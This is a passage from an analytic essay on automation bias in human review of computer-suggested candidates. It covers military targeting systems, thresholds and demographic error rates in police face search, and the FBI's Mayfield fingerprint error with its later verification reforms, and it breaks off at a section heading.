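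The Navy relied more on human judgment. Several sailors took part in identifying each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from enemy might be faulty. In 1988, under extreme stress during a fight with Iranian vessels, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one, so more distrust of the computer would not have saved the airliner. These accidents happened under different pressures and do not show which policy is safer.

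Newer systems make the question more pressing because they save so much time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that an American airborne corps using the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to target identification, needed twenty people to match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand. A military could use the time it saves to check each recommendation or to attack more targets.

That choice is part of the dispute over Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend people as targets. Early press reports alleged that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues say this was likely incorrect, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. They argue that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept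 under the rules of engagement.

The two accounts imply different sources of error. If reviewers had only seconds, they could not have checked much, however sceptical they were. If commanders accepted a low level of confidence, the system would have recommended more people, including more non-combatants, and even a reviewer with plenty of time would have started from a worse list. In both cases, the people who set the procedure would bear much of the responsibility.

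Neither account measures automation bias. Measuring it would require records of cases in which a reviewer approved a recommendation despite having evidence against it, along with some idea of what the same reviewer would have decided without the computer. A short review time, even if reported accurately, shows only that the reviewer had little opportunity to check.

Experiments can't fill this gap yet, because very little published research has studied working intelligence analysts. Cummings and Guerlain tested undergraduates, and Horowitz and Kahn tested the public. Kahn and colleagues describe their study of cadets as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and suggest testing sergeants and career officers next. An experienced analyst may know her subject far better than a cadet does and have other sources to consult. She may also have seen the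 same system give good answers for years, which could make her less likely to consult those sources.

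## One face search run two ways: as an alert and as a ranked list

Face search software set to a high threshold either gives an alert or returns nothing. If no threshold is set, the same software returns a ranked list every time, even when the person sought is not in the database.

### Two modes and two error rates

*Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a report on 203 algorithms by the US standards institute NIST, calls a face search with a threshold "identification" and one without a threshold "investigation". A licensing office would use identification mode to catch people applying for a second driving licence under a false name. Most applicants are honest, so the software should usually return nothing, and staff look only at the occasional alert. A detective with a photograph from a crime scene would use investigation mode, choose how many candidates to see and review them after every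 search.

NIST measures two error rates. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return someone anyway. If N is the number of people in the gallery, R the number of candidates the reviewer examines and T the threshold, then

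FNIR(N, R, T) = (searches where the right person is outside the top R or scores below T) / (all searches for people in the gallery)

FPIR(N, T) = (searches that return at least one person scoring T or more) / (all searches for people not in the gallery)

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive identification rate (FPIR) but raises the false negative identification rate (FNIR), because some of the right people also score below it. Lengthening the list lowers the FNIR without changing the FPIR, because a search counts once toward the FPIR whether it returns one wrong person or two hundred.

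In investigation mode the threshold T is zero, so every search for someone outside the gallery returns candidates, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100%. Only the human reviewer can conclude that the culprit is not in the gallery. Shortening the list doesn't help, because even a single candidate would be the wrong person.

Investigators accept this because the right person often has a low score. NIST's results for one of Microsoft's 2018 algorithms show how much a threshold can cost:

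| Photographs | Right person not ranked first, no threshold | Right person missed, threshold set for an FPIR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Posed police photographs | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Webcam pictures taken in custody | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Unposed pictures, many by press photographers | 3.3% | 34.4% |

With unposed pictures, the algorithm usually ranked the right person first, but about a third of the time his score fell below the threshold, so he was not returned. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) note in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that leading systems are nearly perfect on good photographs but can still have a false positive identification rate (FPIR) above 20% on poor ones.

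### Why a larger gallery gives closer look-alikes

The FPIR depends on how often two different people score above the threshold when the software compares them once. This is the false match rate, or FMR. A stranger stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N strangers in the gallery stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N, and the chance that at least one does not is

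FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With an FMR of one in a billion, a gallery of 10,000 people produces a false positive in about one search in 100,000. A gallery of 10 million produces one in about every 100 searches, and a gallery of a billion in 63 of every 100. As its gallery grows, an agency must therefore keep raising the threshold to hold the FPIR steady, which causes it to miss more culprits. NIST calculated that an algorithm searching 26 million photographs needed an FMR of about one in 10 billion to keep false positives down to one search in 400.

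The formula is an approximation because some people look much more alike than others. NIST found that identical twins often score above even a threshold that allows one false positive in 1,000 searches. Age, sex and ethnicity also affect similarity, so doubling the number of men in a gallery barely affects a search for a woman.

Without a threshold, the FPIR is 1 whatever the gallery's size, but a larger gallery does change who appears on the list. The top-ranked stranger has the highest of N scores, which tends to rise as N does, while the culprit's own score stays the same. This is why large galleries do little harm to searches for people who are in them. The best algorithm in NIST's test failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of searches of a gallery of 640,000 people and in 0.31% of searches of a gallery of 12 million. Larger galleries mainly harm searches for people who are absent,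 because the stranger ranked first tends to look more like the person being sought.

In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with police photographs of Black men. They searched for eight men and excluded the men's own pictures from the results. The average cosine similarity between the probe and the top-ranked stranger rose from 0.18 in a gallery of 500 photographs to 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of 24,000.

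They then tested how convincing these strangers were. In each trial, a student studied pictures of one of the men, took a short break and looked at six faces one at a time. In most trials the man was absent, and the six were the top-ranked stranger and five other men who resembled him less closely. The 104 students picked the stranger in about 8% of trials when he came from the gallery of 500, 9% when he came from the gallery of 5,000 and 20% when he came from the gallery of 24,000. In the trials that used the gallery of 24,000, they picked each of the other five men about 8% of the time on average.

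Gallery size may not explain the whole increase in similarity. The largest gallery came from a later release of the photo collection, and similarity rose more between 5,000 and 24,000 photographs than it did in the tenfold increase from 500 to 5,000. The students also worked from memory, as witnesses do, whereas a reviewer can see both photographs. But police galleries are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the largest in this experiment, so they probably contain even closer look-alikes.

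### A worked example: 1,000 searches of 10 million faces

Whether a search is run as an alert or as a ranked list can affect innocent people. Suppose, for example, that a police force runs 1,000 searches, each for a different culprit, against a gallery of 10 million people that includes 600 of the culprits.

Suppose that in identification mode the FMR is one in a billion, the software misses 10% of the culprits who are in the gallery, and it displays only the highest-scoring person above the threshold. It finds the culprit in 540 searches. Of the other 460 searches, 400 are for people outside the gallery and 60 are for culprits the software missed. Each of these 460 has about a 1% chance of returning an innocent person, so about 5 innocent people are flagged. If the software displayed everyone above the threshold, about 5 more would appear beside culprits it correctly found.

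Suppose that in investigation mode every search returns a list of 20 names, and that 95% of the culprits in the gallery appear on the list returned for their search. The culprit is then on 570 lists and absent from the other 430.

| | Alert | List of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Culprits the reviewer sees | 540 | 570 |
| Innocent faces the reviewer sees | about 5 | 19,430 |
| Searches that return only innocent people | about 5 | 430 |
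| Innocent people named if the reviewer picks someone from 10% of culprit-absent lists | | 43 |
| The same at 40% | | 172 |

The ranked list includes 30 more culprits than the alert does. But the reviewer must reject everyone on 430 of the lists, and even if she does so nine times in ten, she names 43 innocent people. The alert flags about 5 innocent people before any review.

The table overstates how well the list works, because it leaves out cases where the reviewer picks the wrong person even though the culprit is there. She can also fail to recognise the culprit, and if she misses more than about one in twenty of the 570, she will identify fewer culprits than a colleague who accepts every alert. The 10% and 40% are invented, and real error rates depend on the reviewer and the photographs.

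Two other assumptions matter more, the first being that a threshold misses only 10% of the culprits. With the unposed photographs in NIST's test, the Microsoft algorithm would have found about 394 of the 600 culprits in identification mode, but ranked about 580 of them first in investigation mode. Having 186 more culprits within reach gives a detective a much stronger case for using a list, even though it contains just as many innocent people.

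The share of culprits who are in the gallery also matters. If the gallery contains only 100 of the 1,000 culprits, the alert finds 90 of them and flags about 9 innocent people. The ranked lists include 95 culprits, which leaves 905 lists without one. A reviewer who picks someone from 10% of those 905 lists names about 90 innocent people. Nearly half the people she names are innocent, although she is no more careless than before.

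Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes a review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate, which found that many custody photographs were too poor to match. Police Scotland searched the UK's national police database with 3,813 probes in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review*. Even with a 2% match rate, more than 2% of the culprits may have been in the database. But when a culprit's photograph is unusable, the list will consist of other people, as it would if the culprit were absent.

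### How alerts go wrong

Alerts have their own problems, beginning with false alarms. A camera might compare 50,000 passers-by with a list of wanted people, ten of whom walk past. If the software finds nine of the ten and has an FPIR of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one innocent passer-by in a thousand, it raises 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. About 85% of the alerts are false despite the low FPIR.

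Officers who have stopped several innocent people may start to ignore the alerts, including correct ones. This is often called the cry-wolf effect, and here it would be a form of algorithm aversion. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the camera would also miss more wanted people.

An officer can also defer to an alert. In the worked example, about 99% of the alerts name the culprit, so an officer could check hundreds without finding a mistake. The earlier experiments suggest that she would then check less carefully. The few wrong alerts would also be hard to catch, because only a very close look-alike can pass a one-in-a-billion threshold. Most faces on a list of twenty resemble the probe less closely. Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint, which misled FBI examiners in 2004, was also a close non-match.

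When an alert names one person, that person may have to prove it wrong. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that the London police's live cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist. Thompson says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

An alert system can also mislead by returning nothing. About 455 of the 1,000 searches in the example produce no alert, and in 59 of those the culprit is in the gallery. A detective who assumes that no alert means the police have no photograph of the culprit would make an omission error in about 13% of the searches without an alert.

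### The tests of Britain's police database

British police forces search the Police National Database with software from the German company Cognitec. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software with photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets. NPL searched a gallery of about 180,000 police photographs, first with another picture of the volunteer in it and then without one. Each search could return up to 200 candidates, though police lists may be shorter.

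| Threshold | Right person returned when in the gallery | Someone returned when the right person was absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

On these photographs, a threshold of 0.85 seems like a good choice because it eliminates nearly all the false positives and misses fewer than 3% of the right people. But most of the pictures were sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and a security camera may capture far fewer.

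The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test gallery. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, puts it at over 16.5 million facial records, and Wilding and Boffey put it at more than 19 million photographs. If the formula for the FPIR held exactly, a gallery of 19 million would raise the FPIR from 2.7% to about 94% at a threshold of 0.80, and from 0.2% to about 19% at 0.85. These figures are rough, because false positives were concentrated among certain groups and the test gallery had equal numbers from each, but they show why a threshold that works in a small test may not work in the full database.

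False positive rates varied widely by race and sex. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women who were not in the database wrongly returned someone 9.9% of the time. The rate was 5.3% for Asian men, 3.0% for Asian women, 0.4% for Black men, 0.1% for white women and zero for white men. People under 42 also had more false positives than older people. The test included only 60 Black women, so the roughly hundredfold difference between Black and white women is imprecise, but it is far too large to be due to chance.

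The direct harm from these false positives falls on people in the gallery who resemble the person in the probe and are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. A Black woman with an old custody photograph is therefore more likely than a white man to appear as a suspect in someone else's case.

NPL also looked at who ranked first when the right person was not in the gallery. With equal numbers of probes from each group and no threshold, Black women made up 20% of the top-ranked candidates and white men 13%. At a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 37% and 4%, but two-thirds of the searches returned no candidates. Out of 100 searches, the number with a Black woman wrongly ranked first therefore fell from 20 to about 13, and the number with a white man from 13 to about 1. The moderate threshold protected everyone to some extent, but white men far more. At 0.90 there were no false positives in any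 group, but the software missed 13% of Black people who were in the gallery, compared with 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

The mix of people the police search for can affect who is wrongly suggested more than the software does. When NPL adjusted the probes to match arrest figures, white men made up 47% of the top-ranked wrong candidates in searches without a threshold, because most of the people arrested were white men.

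The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no misses and no false positives at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on the software's own scale. The test used the same volunteers and a gallery of the same size. Even if all 3,914 searches for absent people were independent, zero false positives would be compatible with a true FPIR of up to about 0.08%, which would grow to about 8% in a gallery of 19 million. These results are good evidence that the new software is better than the old, but not that it will make no mistakes with blurred images in the full database.

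### The dispute over raising the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the unequal errors in September 2024, more than a year before the results became public. According to Wilding and Boffey, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council's documents show that the share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed its decision the month after it was made.

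Whether the forces were right depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. A potential match is anyone above the threshold, so the fall from 56% to 14% includes both culprits and innocent people. The higher threshold worked as intended if most of the lost candidates were look-alikes, but the forces lost a useful tool if many were culprits in poor photographs. Finding out would require following up a sample of searches to identify the people in the probes.

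The forces' complaint was plausible, because NIST's results for unposed pictures suggest that the loss of culprits could have been large. The NPL figures might suggest a small loss, but they come from good photographs. The concern that many of the forces' leads had pointed to innocent people was also plausible. Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use.

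As of November 2025, the council's documents recorded no reports from forces of wrongful arrests caused by searches of the database. This is weak reassurance, because innocent people can be questioned without being arrested, and nobody knows how many have been questioned after a search. A force might also fail to recognise that a search had led to a wrongful arrest. British forces ran more than half a million of these searches between 2018 and 2024, so even a low error rate could affect many people.

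The information regulator had not known about the bias either. In ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said that the regulator had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which has reached version 5.9. Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias.

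The Home Office defends the system partly by saying that trained officers review every result, but inspectors found weaknesses in that safeguard in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, says that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence and needed further inquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users had also submitted search images that were blurred or contained several faces.

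Those findings affect the choice of threshold. A low threshold is easier to defend when reviewers reject most look-alikes and investigators look for independent evidence. If some investigators treat a match as proof, each innocent person the low threshold adds to a list is at greater risk of wrongful identification.

### Predicting whether the person is in the gallery

A list would be safer if the software could also indicate when the person sought is probably not in the gallery. Scores are unreliable for this because a blurred probe image lowers them even for the right person. Pangelinan and colleagues instead run the same search with ten separately trained versions of one face recognition program. If all ten rank the same person first, the method predicts that the person sought is in the gallery; otherwise, it predicts that he is not.

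The reasoning is that a culprit in the gallery should score as similar to the probe in every version, while the best look-alike will vary between versions. With sharp photographs, all ten versions ranked the right person first whenever he was in the gallery. When he was absent, their top-ranked candidates included about four different people on average.

Pangelinan and colleagues compared this method with a fixed threshold, which they had set using sharp photographs, and with the best threshold for each gallery and level of image quality, which a police force could not know in advance. The table gives the results for a gallery of 12,500 people. In each cell, the first figure is the share of people in the gallery whom the method classified as present, and the second is the share of people not in the gallery whom it classified as absent.

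| Probe | Fixed threshold | Best possible threshold | Agreement of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 99.8% / 99.8% | 99.8% / 99.8% | 100% / 93.9% |
| Reduced to 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% / 100% | 89.5% / 89.4% | 84.3% / 96.5% |
| Reduced to 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% / 100% | 64.1% / 65.4% | 33.2% / 98.4% |

The fixed threshold worked well on sharp photographs but rejected nearly everyone when the images were very poor. A police force that sets a threshold using good photographs and then searches with security footage runs this risk. With the worst images, agreement among the ten versions kept a third of the people who were present and still rejected almost all searches for people who were absent.

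When all ten versions gave the same match and the right person was in the gallery, the match was correct at least 97% of the time. That figure excludes searches for people who weren't in the gallery, so it is not the chance that a person matched this way is the culprit. For the worst images, and with the earlier example's 600 culprits in the gallery and 400 absent, the method would match about 193 culprits and 12 innocent people. It would also discard about 400 searches in which the culprit was in the gallery. The best possible threshold would return far more of the culprits, but it would also return a match in about 138 of the 400 searches for absent people.

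A police force could use the method to withhold lists that probably don't include the culprit, or keep every list and attach a warning to the doubtful ones. But the method could itself lead to automation bias, because a reviewer who learns that ten versions of the program agree may treat each result as independent evidence. The ten versions had the same design and training photographs and differed only in the random numbers from which their training started, so they can make the same mistakes.

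The method also needs testing at a realistic scale. Pangelinan and colleagues used only photographs of Black men, degraded them artificially and searched galleries of at most about 13,000 people. They warn that a much larger gallery could contain a look-alike similar enough for all ten versions to agree on. The culprit's identical twin might produce the same result in a gallery of any size.

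## The Mayfield fingerprint error: a close non-match found by a database search

Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, spent two weeks in jail in May 2004 because the FBI wrongly matched his fingerprint to one from the Madrid train bombings. A database search had returned his print on a list of 20 candidates. Three FBI examiners and an outside expert were all experienced and had enough time to examine the print, but they wrongly agreed that it matched.

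### From a plastic bag in Madrid to an arrest in Oregon

The bombs killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004. That day, Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations, and the bag had fingerprints on it. They sent digital images of the prints to the FBI through Interpol, according to the *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, part of a 2006 report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

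Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint laboratory, marked features on the clearer prints and searched three databases of prints, one from criminal arrests, one from military service and government jobs, and one from suspected terrorists. The FBI's system covered more than 47 million people. Each search returned up to 20 candidates with scores but no names.

Green found no match on the civil and terrorist lists. On the criminal list, he settled on the fourth-ranked candidate, a left index finger. He then stopped comparing, as examiners in the laboratory usually did after finding a match. The finger belonged to Mayfield, whom police had arrested as a teenager over a car burglary. The case was dismissed.

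Michael Wieners, the unit chief, looked at the two prints on Green's screen and said the comparison looked good. He asked John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, to verify it. Massey waited for Mayfield's original inked prints and confirmed the match on 19 March. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally. Both noticed differences as well as similarities, and neither had time to finish. One worried about the upper left part of the Madrid print, which did not fit Mayfield's finger, but may have mentioned this to Green only in passing.

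FBI agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home. They found nothing that tied him to the bombings and no record of foreign travel. The affidavit for his arrest suggested that he might have travelled under a false name and so might use false papers to flee. One FBI supervisor said this suggestion rested on something agents had found in his home, but prosecutors had drafted the passage before the search. The only other basis that officials could name to the Inspector General was the fingerprint match. The affidavit thus treated the lack of travel records as a reason to detain Mayfield, when it should have counted in his favour.

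On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI Laboratory told its agents that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Wieners flew to Madrid to explain the match. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity, but also differences they could not reconcile, and they agreed to look again. According to the affidavit submitted to the judge, the examiners had seemed satisfied by the end of the meeting, but two Spanish officials who were there deny this.

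When reporters began asking about an American suspect, the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, meaning someone whose testimony a grand jury needs. The judge later ordered prosecutors to give the print to an independent expert. Mayfield's lawyers chose Kenneth Moses, a former San Francisco police examiner, from three experts the FBI Laboratory had recommended. On 19 May, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's.

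The FBI learned the same day that the Spanish police had matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. They had found his name on documents in the ruins of a flat where suspects had blown themselves up, and they had his fingerprints on file from an immigration case. His right middle finger matched the print, including the upper left part, and his thumb matched another print on the bag.

The judge released Mayfield the next day, although prosecutors still maintained that the print was his. On 24 May the FBI withdrew the match and apologised, but it declared the print of no value for identification. Its examiners did not agree that the print was Daoud's until June. The FBI had to obtain Daoud's prints from Spain, so they were probably not in the databases that Green had searched. If so, none of Green's three candidate lists included the culprit.

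### Ten ridge details in common

Fingerprint examiners look for places where a ridge ends or splits in two. Green charted 15 such points that he believed the Madrid print and Mayfield's finger had in common. When other FBI examiners later identified Daoud, they used ten of the same points. *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, another chapter of the 2006 report, treats the resemblance between Mayfield's and Daoud's prints as a major cause of the error.

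The ten points lay in similar positions on both men's fingers, with a consistent number of ridges between the points. A ridge that ended on one man's finger often split on the other's, but the Madrid print was too unclear to show whether its ridges ended or split.

The Inspector General called such a resemblance extremely unusual. In published examples, prints from different people had shared only eight or nine matching points, even when someone had cropped the images to hide the differences. Moses said he had never seen or read of two people sharing eight points, and that this moved him towards a match.

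That kind of experience is a poor guide to what a huge search can find. Suppose that only one finger in 100 million resembled the Madrid print as closely as Mayfield's did. A suspect detectives had found in some other way would have about a one in 10 million chance of having such a finger. Among the 470 million fingers of 47 million people, there would be about five. An examiner could spend a career comparing prints with those of named suspects and never see such a close resemblance, then see one in a single database search.

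The ten points were also weaker evidence than they looked, because the computer had used some of them to choose Mayfield. He was on the list because his print agreed with the Madrid print on those points, and the examiners then counted that agreement again as evidence that he had touched the bag.

### What a certification official had seen

Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner for the US Postal Inspection Service, sat for 14 years on a board that investigated complaints of wrong identifications by certified examiners. He told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 such errors, most of them by local police. In all but one, a computer search had selected the candidate.

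Whether this makes searches dangerous depends on how many identifications came from searches in the first place. Suppose that 24 of 25 errors came from searches, and let p be the share of all identifications that did. An identification from a search was then

24 × (1 − p) / p

times as likely to be wrong as any other. If searches produced half of all identifications, the figure is 24. If they produced 96%, it is 1, and searches were no riskier than other methods.

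Smith gave no value for p. It was probably well below 96%, since examiners also compare prints with those of suspects the police have already named, so his account suggests that searches carry a higher risk. It doesn't show how much higher, or how often a search leads to a wrong identification. It also covers only discovered errors. A man linked to a crime only by a fingerprint is likely to protest, and the lack of other evidence may lead people to listen. If the police already suspect him for other reasons, a wrong match may seem to confirm their suspicion.

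By 2006, the FBI laboratory had made about 1,200 identifications from database searches, according to *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*. After the Mayfield case, the laboratory had other examiners recheck 174 that rested on a single print, without telling them the original result. They confirmed all 174, according to the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). Zero errors in 174 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%. This estimate assumes that the second examiner would have noticed a mistake, but a print similar enough to mislead one examiner may mislead another.

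### Reading Mayfield's finger back into the Madrid print

The resemblance accounts for ten of Green's 15 points. Daoud's finger has no ridge ending or split at the other five, which were only blurs or gaps in the Madrid print. The Inspector General concluded that Green had reasoned backwards after finding ten similarities, and had begun to see details from Mayfield's clear print in the unclear parts of the Madrid print.

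The best evidence for this is Green's coding for the search, which he did before he had seen Mayfield's print. He marked seven points, four as ridge endings and three as splits. During the comparison he changed the type of four of them and moved a fifth by one ridge, and every change made the Madrid print look more like Mayfield's. Four of those five original readings later proved right. Green said he routinely ignored his coding once he began to compare, so he never had to ask why he had read the print differently a day or two earlier.

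The examiners also relied on pores and other tiny features, none of which corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints. Wieners found one pair of dots very persuasive, though the dots appeared in one of Mayfield's inked prints but not in another from the same day or in those from his teenage arrest. Many other specks in the Madrid print did not match Mayfield, and the examiners apparently attributed these to distortion.

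The examiners also explained away larger differences. Green decided that the upper left part came from a separate touch, either by another person or by a part of Mayfield's finger that his inked prints did not show. Wieners said that this area had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted the explanation. Apart from a gap, the print had none of the usual signs of a double touch, such as crossing or misaligned ridges. Two points were also 1.52 mm apart in the Madrid print but 1.09 mm apart in Mayfield's, which Green attributed to the finger slipping or twisting. But other distances in roughly the same direction were shorter in the Madrid print, and slipping could not adequately explain both differences.

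Some volunteers in the life-support experiments also dismissed evidence against a wrong diagnosis, but that diagnosis came from a computer. The FBI examiners were defending a conclusion that Green had reached himself. Their computer had suggested 20 people, and Green decided that one of them had touched the bag.

### Why the computer's ranking does not explain the choice

Green chose the candidate ranked fourth, whereas an examiner who deferred to the computer's ranking would have chosen the first. He had also rejected everyone on two other lists and searched at least seven other prints from Spain without declaring a match, so he clearly did not assume that a list must contain the right person.

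An examiner compared Mayfield's fingerprint with the Madrid print only because the computer had picked it out of millions for its similarity. No detective had any reason to suspect a lawyer in Oregon. The Inspector General notes that the system was working as its designers intended.

The FBI had also asked an international panel of seven fingerprint experts to review the case in June 2004. Some thought the computer's suggestion of a match had swayed Green. The Inspector General disagreed, because the computer had offered 20 candidates and the examiners knew that most searches end without an identification.

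That reply rules out deference to the top rank, but the list could still have influenced Green in other ways. He might have judged the same print more harshly if it had been ranked twentieth, or if a colleague had handed it to him without any list. A single case can't settle this, because nobody knows what he would have done. Settling it would require an experiment in which examiners see the same print at different ranks.

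The order of a list can also matter even if the examiner doesn't defer to the computer. An examiner who works down the list and stops at the first convincing print may be misled by a candidate near the top before he sees those below. If Daoud had been ninth on Green's list, Green might never have looked at his print.

### Verifiers who knew the answer

Massey knew before he began that Green had declared a match. Several members of the panel thought this had tainted his check, and Wieners admitted that his respect for both men had biased his own review. Wieners also said that he had not had to settle any disagreements between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. This may be because the first examiners were very careful, but verifiers may also have become used to agreeing with them.

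The Inspector General found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning. Colleagues said he would not let another examiner's opinion influence him. The investigators also gave weight to the fact that Moses made the same mistake, though he had no FBI colleagues to contradict.

But Moses evidently knew what the FBI had concluded, since he later described how his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake shows that pressure from colleagues was not necessary for the error, but knowing the FBI's answer may still have contributed to it.

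The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's conclusion, certainly after Wieners had presented it to them, and the three teams that re-examined the print still rejected the match. Evidently, a second examiner can know the first conclusion and still disagree. The Spanish examiners may have found it easier to disagree because they worked for a different laboratory, which had already put its doubts in writing.

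The match led agents to gather information about Mayfield that then made the match seem more plausible. The laboratory did not know his religion when it made the match, but by the time the Spanish objected, the examiners had heard that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The Inspector General concluded that these facts likely contributed to their failure to reconsider. Wieners said the laboratory might have caught the error if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American television advertisements.

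### Whether the examiners could have avoided the error

The Inspector General thought the examiners could have avoided the error, despite the unusual resemblance. The investigators' expert consultants agreed that the differences, taken together, should have ruled out a match. Each of Green's explanations for the differences was plausible by itself, but there were too many of them. The laboratory's own rule was that a single unexplained difference ruled out an identification, and the Inspector General's report argues that examiners should be as certain of an explanation as of the match itself. Smith said that a side-by-side comparison should have quickly excluded Mayfield.

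These experts all knew that Mayfield was the wrong man, which made it easier for them to take the differences seriously. The Spanish examiners did not know this in April 2004, but they noticed the upper left area and reported a negative result a month before anyone had identified Daoud. Their result is much stronger evidence that a careful examiner could have got it right.

The FBI at first blamed a substandard digital image, but its own examiners and the outside experts later agreed that the image had not caused the error. Green and his colleagues had not broken any explicit laboratory rule. The written procedures did not mention backward reasoning, and did not require examiners to record the differences they saw or how they explained them.

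### Recorded analysis, blind verification and decoys

The obvious remedy for backward reasoning is to make examiners record what they see in the unknown print before they look at any candidate's print. The Inspector General recommended this in 2006 but worried about the extra work, since most searches find no match, and so suggested that examiners could glance through the candidates first. If one looked promising, they would set it aside and finish recording their analysis of the unknown print before making a full comparison.

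By 2011 the FBI had adopted a stricter rule requiring examiners to complete and record their analysis before seeing any known print, even for a database search. If they later relied on a feature they had not marked, they had to record it on a separate photograph. They also needed physical evidence to claim that distortion had caused a difference between the prints.

A record alone does not prevent backward reasoning. Green ignored his own coding, which partly recorded what he had first seen. The new rule is more useful because it makes later changes visible to the examiner and anyone who checks the work. The laboratory's procedures still do not explicitly forbid backward reasoning, although its training materials tell examiners to treat a changed reading with caution.

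To improve verification, the Inspector General proposed mixing decoys, pairs of similar prints from different people, into a small percentage of all cases. The decoys would be packaged like real matches, so verifiers could never be sure that a colleague had already found a match, and those who approved everything would eventually approve a decoy. The report also suggested a second independent verification whenever a database search had identified someone from a single print, as in Mayfield's case.

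According to the Inspector General's follow-up, the FBI tried to make decoys but found it difficult and time-consuming. It instead introduced blind verification for cases in which an examiner reaches only one identification, exclusion or inconclusive result. The second examiner can't assume the first one found a match, because exclusions and inconclusive results are also verified this way. A single identification gets an ordinary verification as well as a blind one.

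A supervisor chooses the blind verifier from a different team and supplies unmarked photographs. The package leaves out the screen images from the database search because they would reveal that the computer had selected the candidate. *The Madrid Fingerprint Error*, a set of FBI Laboratory slides by Gische, adds that the verifier does not learn who the first examiner was or anything about the case. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the earlier conclusion from the package.

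There is some evidence that independent checks work. In an FBI study using prints meant to resemble the results of a search of more than 58 million people, independent checks by other examiners caught every false match. Disagreement also seems to have become more normal. Every examiner the Inspector General interviewed for the follow-up had been involved in at least a few cases where the examiner and verifier disagreed.

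The laboratory also now requires a blind verification of any conclusion it reaches after a dispute with another agency. In 2004, it had asked the same examiners to look again. Its examiners no longer testify that they are 100% certain, and new recruits spend six weeks of their classroom course on the method of comparison, up from about four hours. By June 2011, the Inspector General considered 17 of the 18 recommendations closed. The FBI was still completing the review of death penalty cases required by the last one.

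Even a blind verifier in 2004 would have seen the ten points that Mayfield's and Daoud's prints had in common. Decoys could have shown how often verifiers accept a print that close. Ordinary exclusions can't show this because most of them are much easier. One of the Inspector General's consultants warned that such difficult pairs are rare and hard to find. A large database could supply them if the laboratory ran prints from known sources through it and kept the most similar prints from other people.

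## The fingerprint list experiment: moving the true match up and down

The Mayfield case did not show whether a candidate's position on the list influences examiners. To test this, the psychologist Itiel Dror and the fingerprint specialist Kasey Wertheim moved the true match up and down candidate lists given to working examiners. They found that its position affected whether examiners recognised it. Examiners were also more likely to make a wrong identification at the top of the list, and sometimes did so even though the true match was further down.

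### 3,680 lists in ordinary casework

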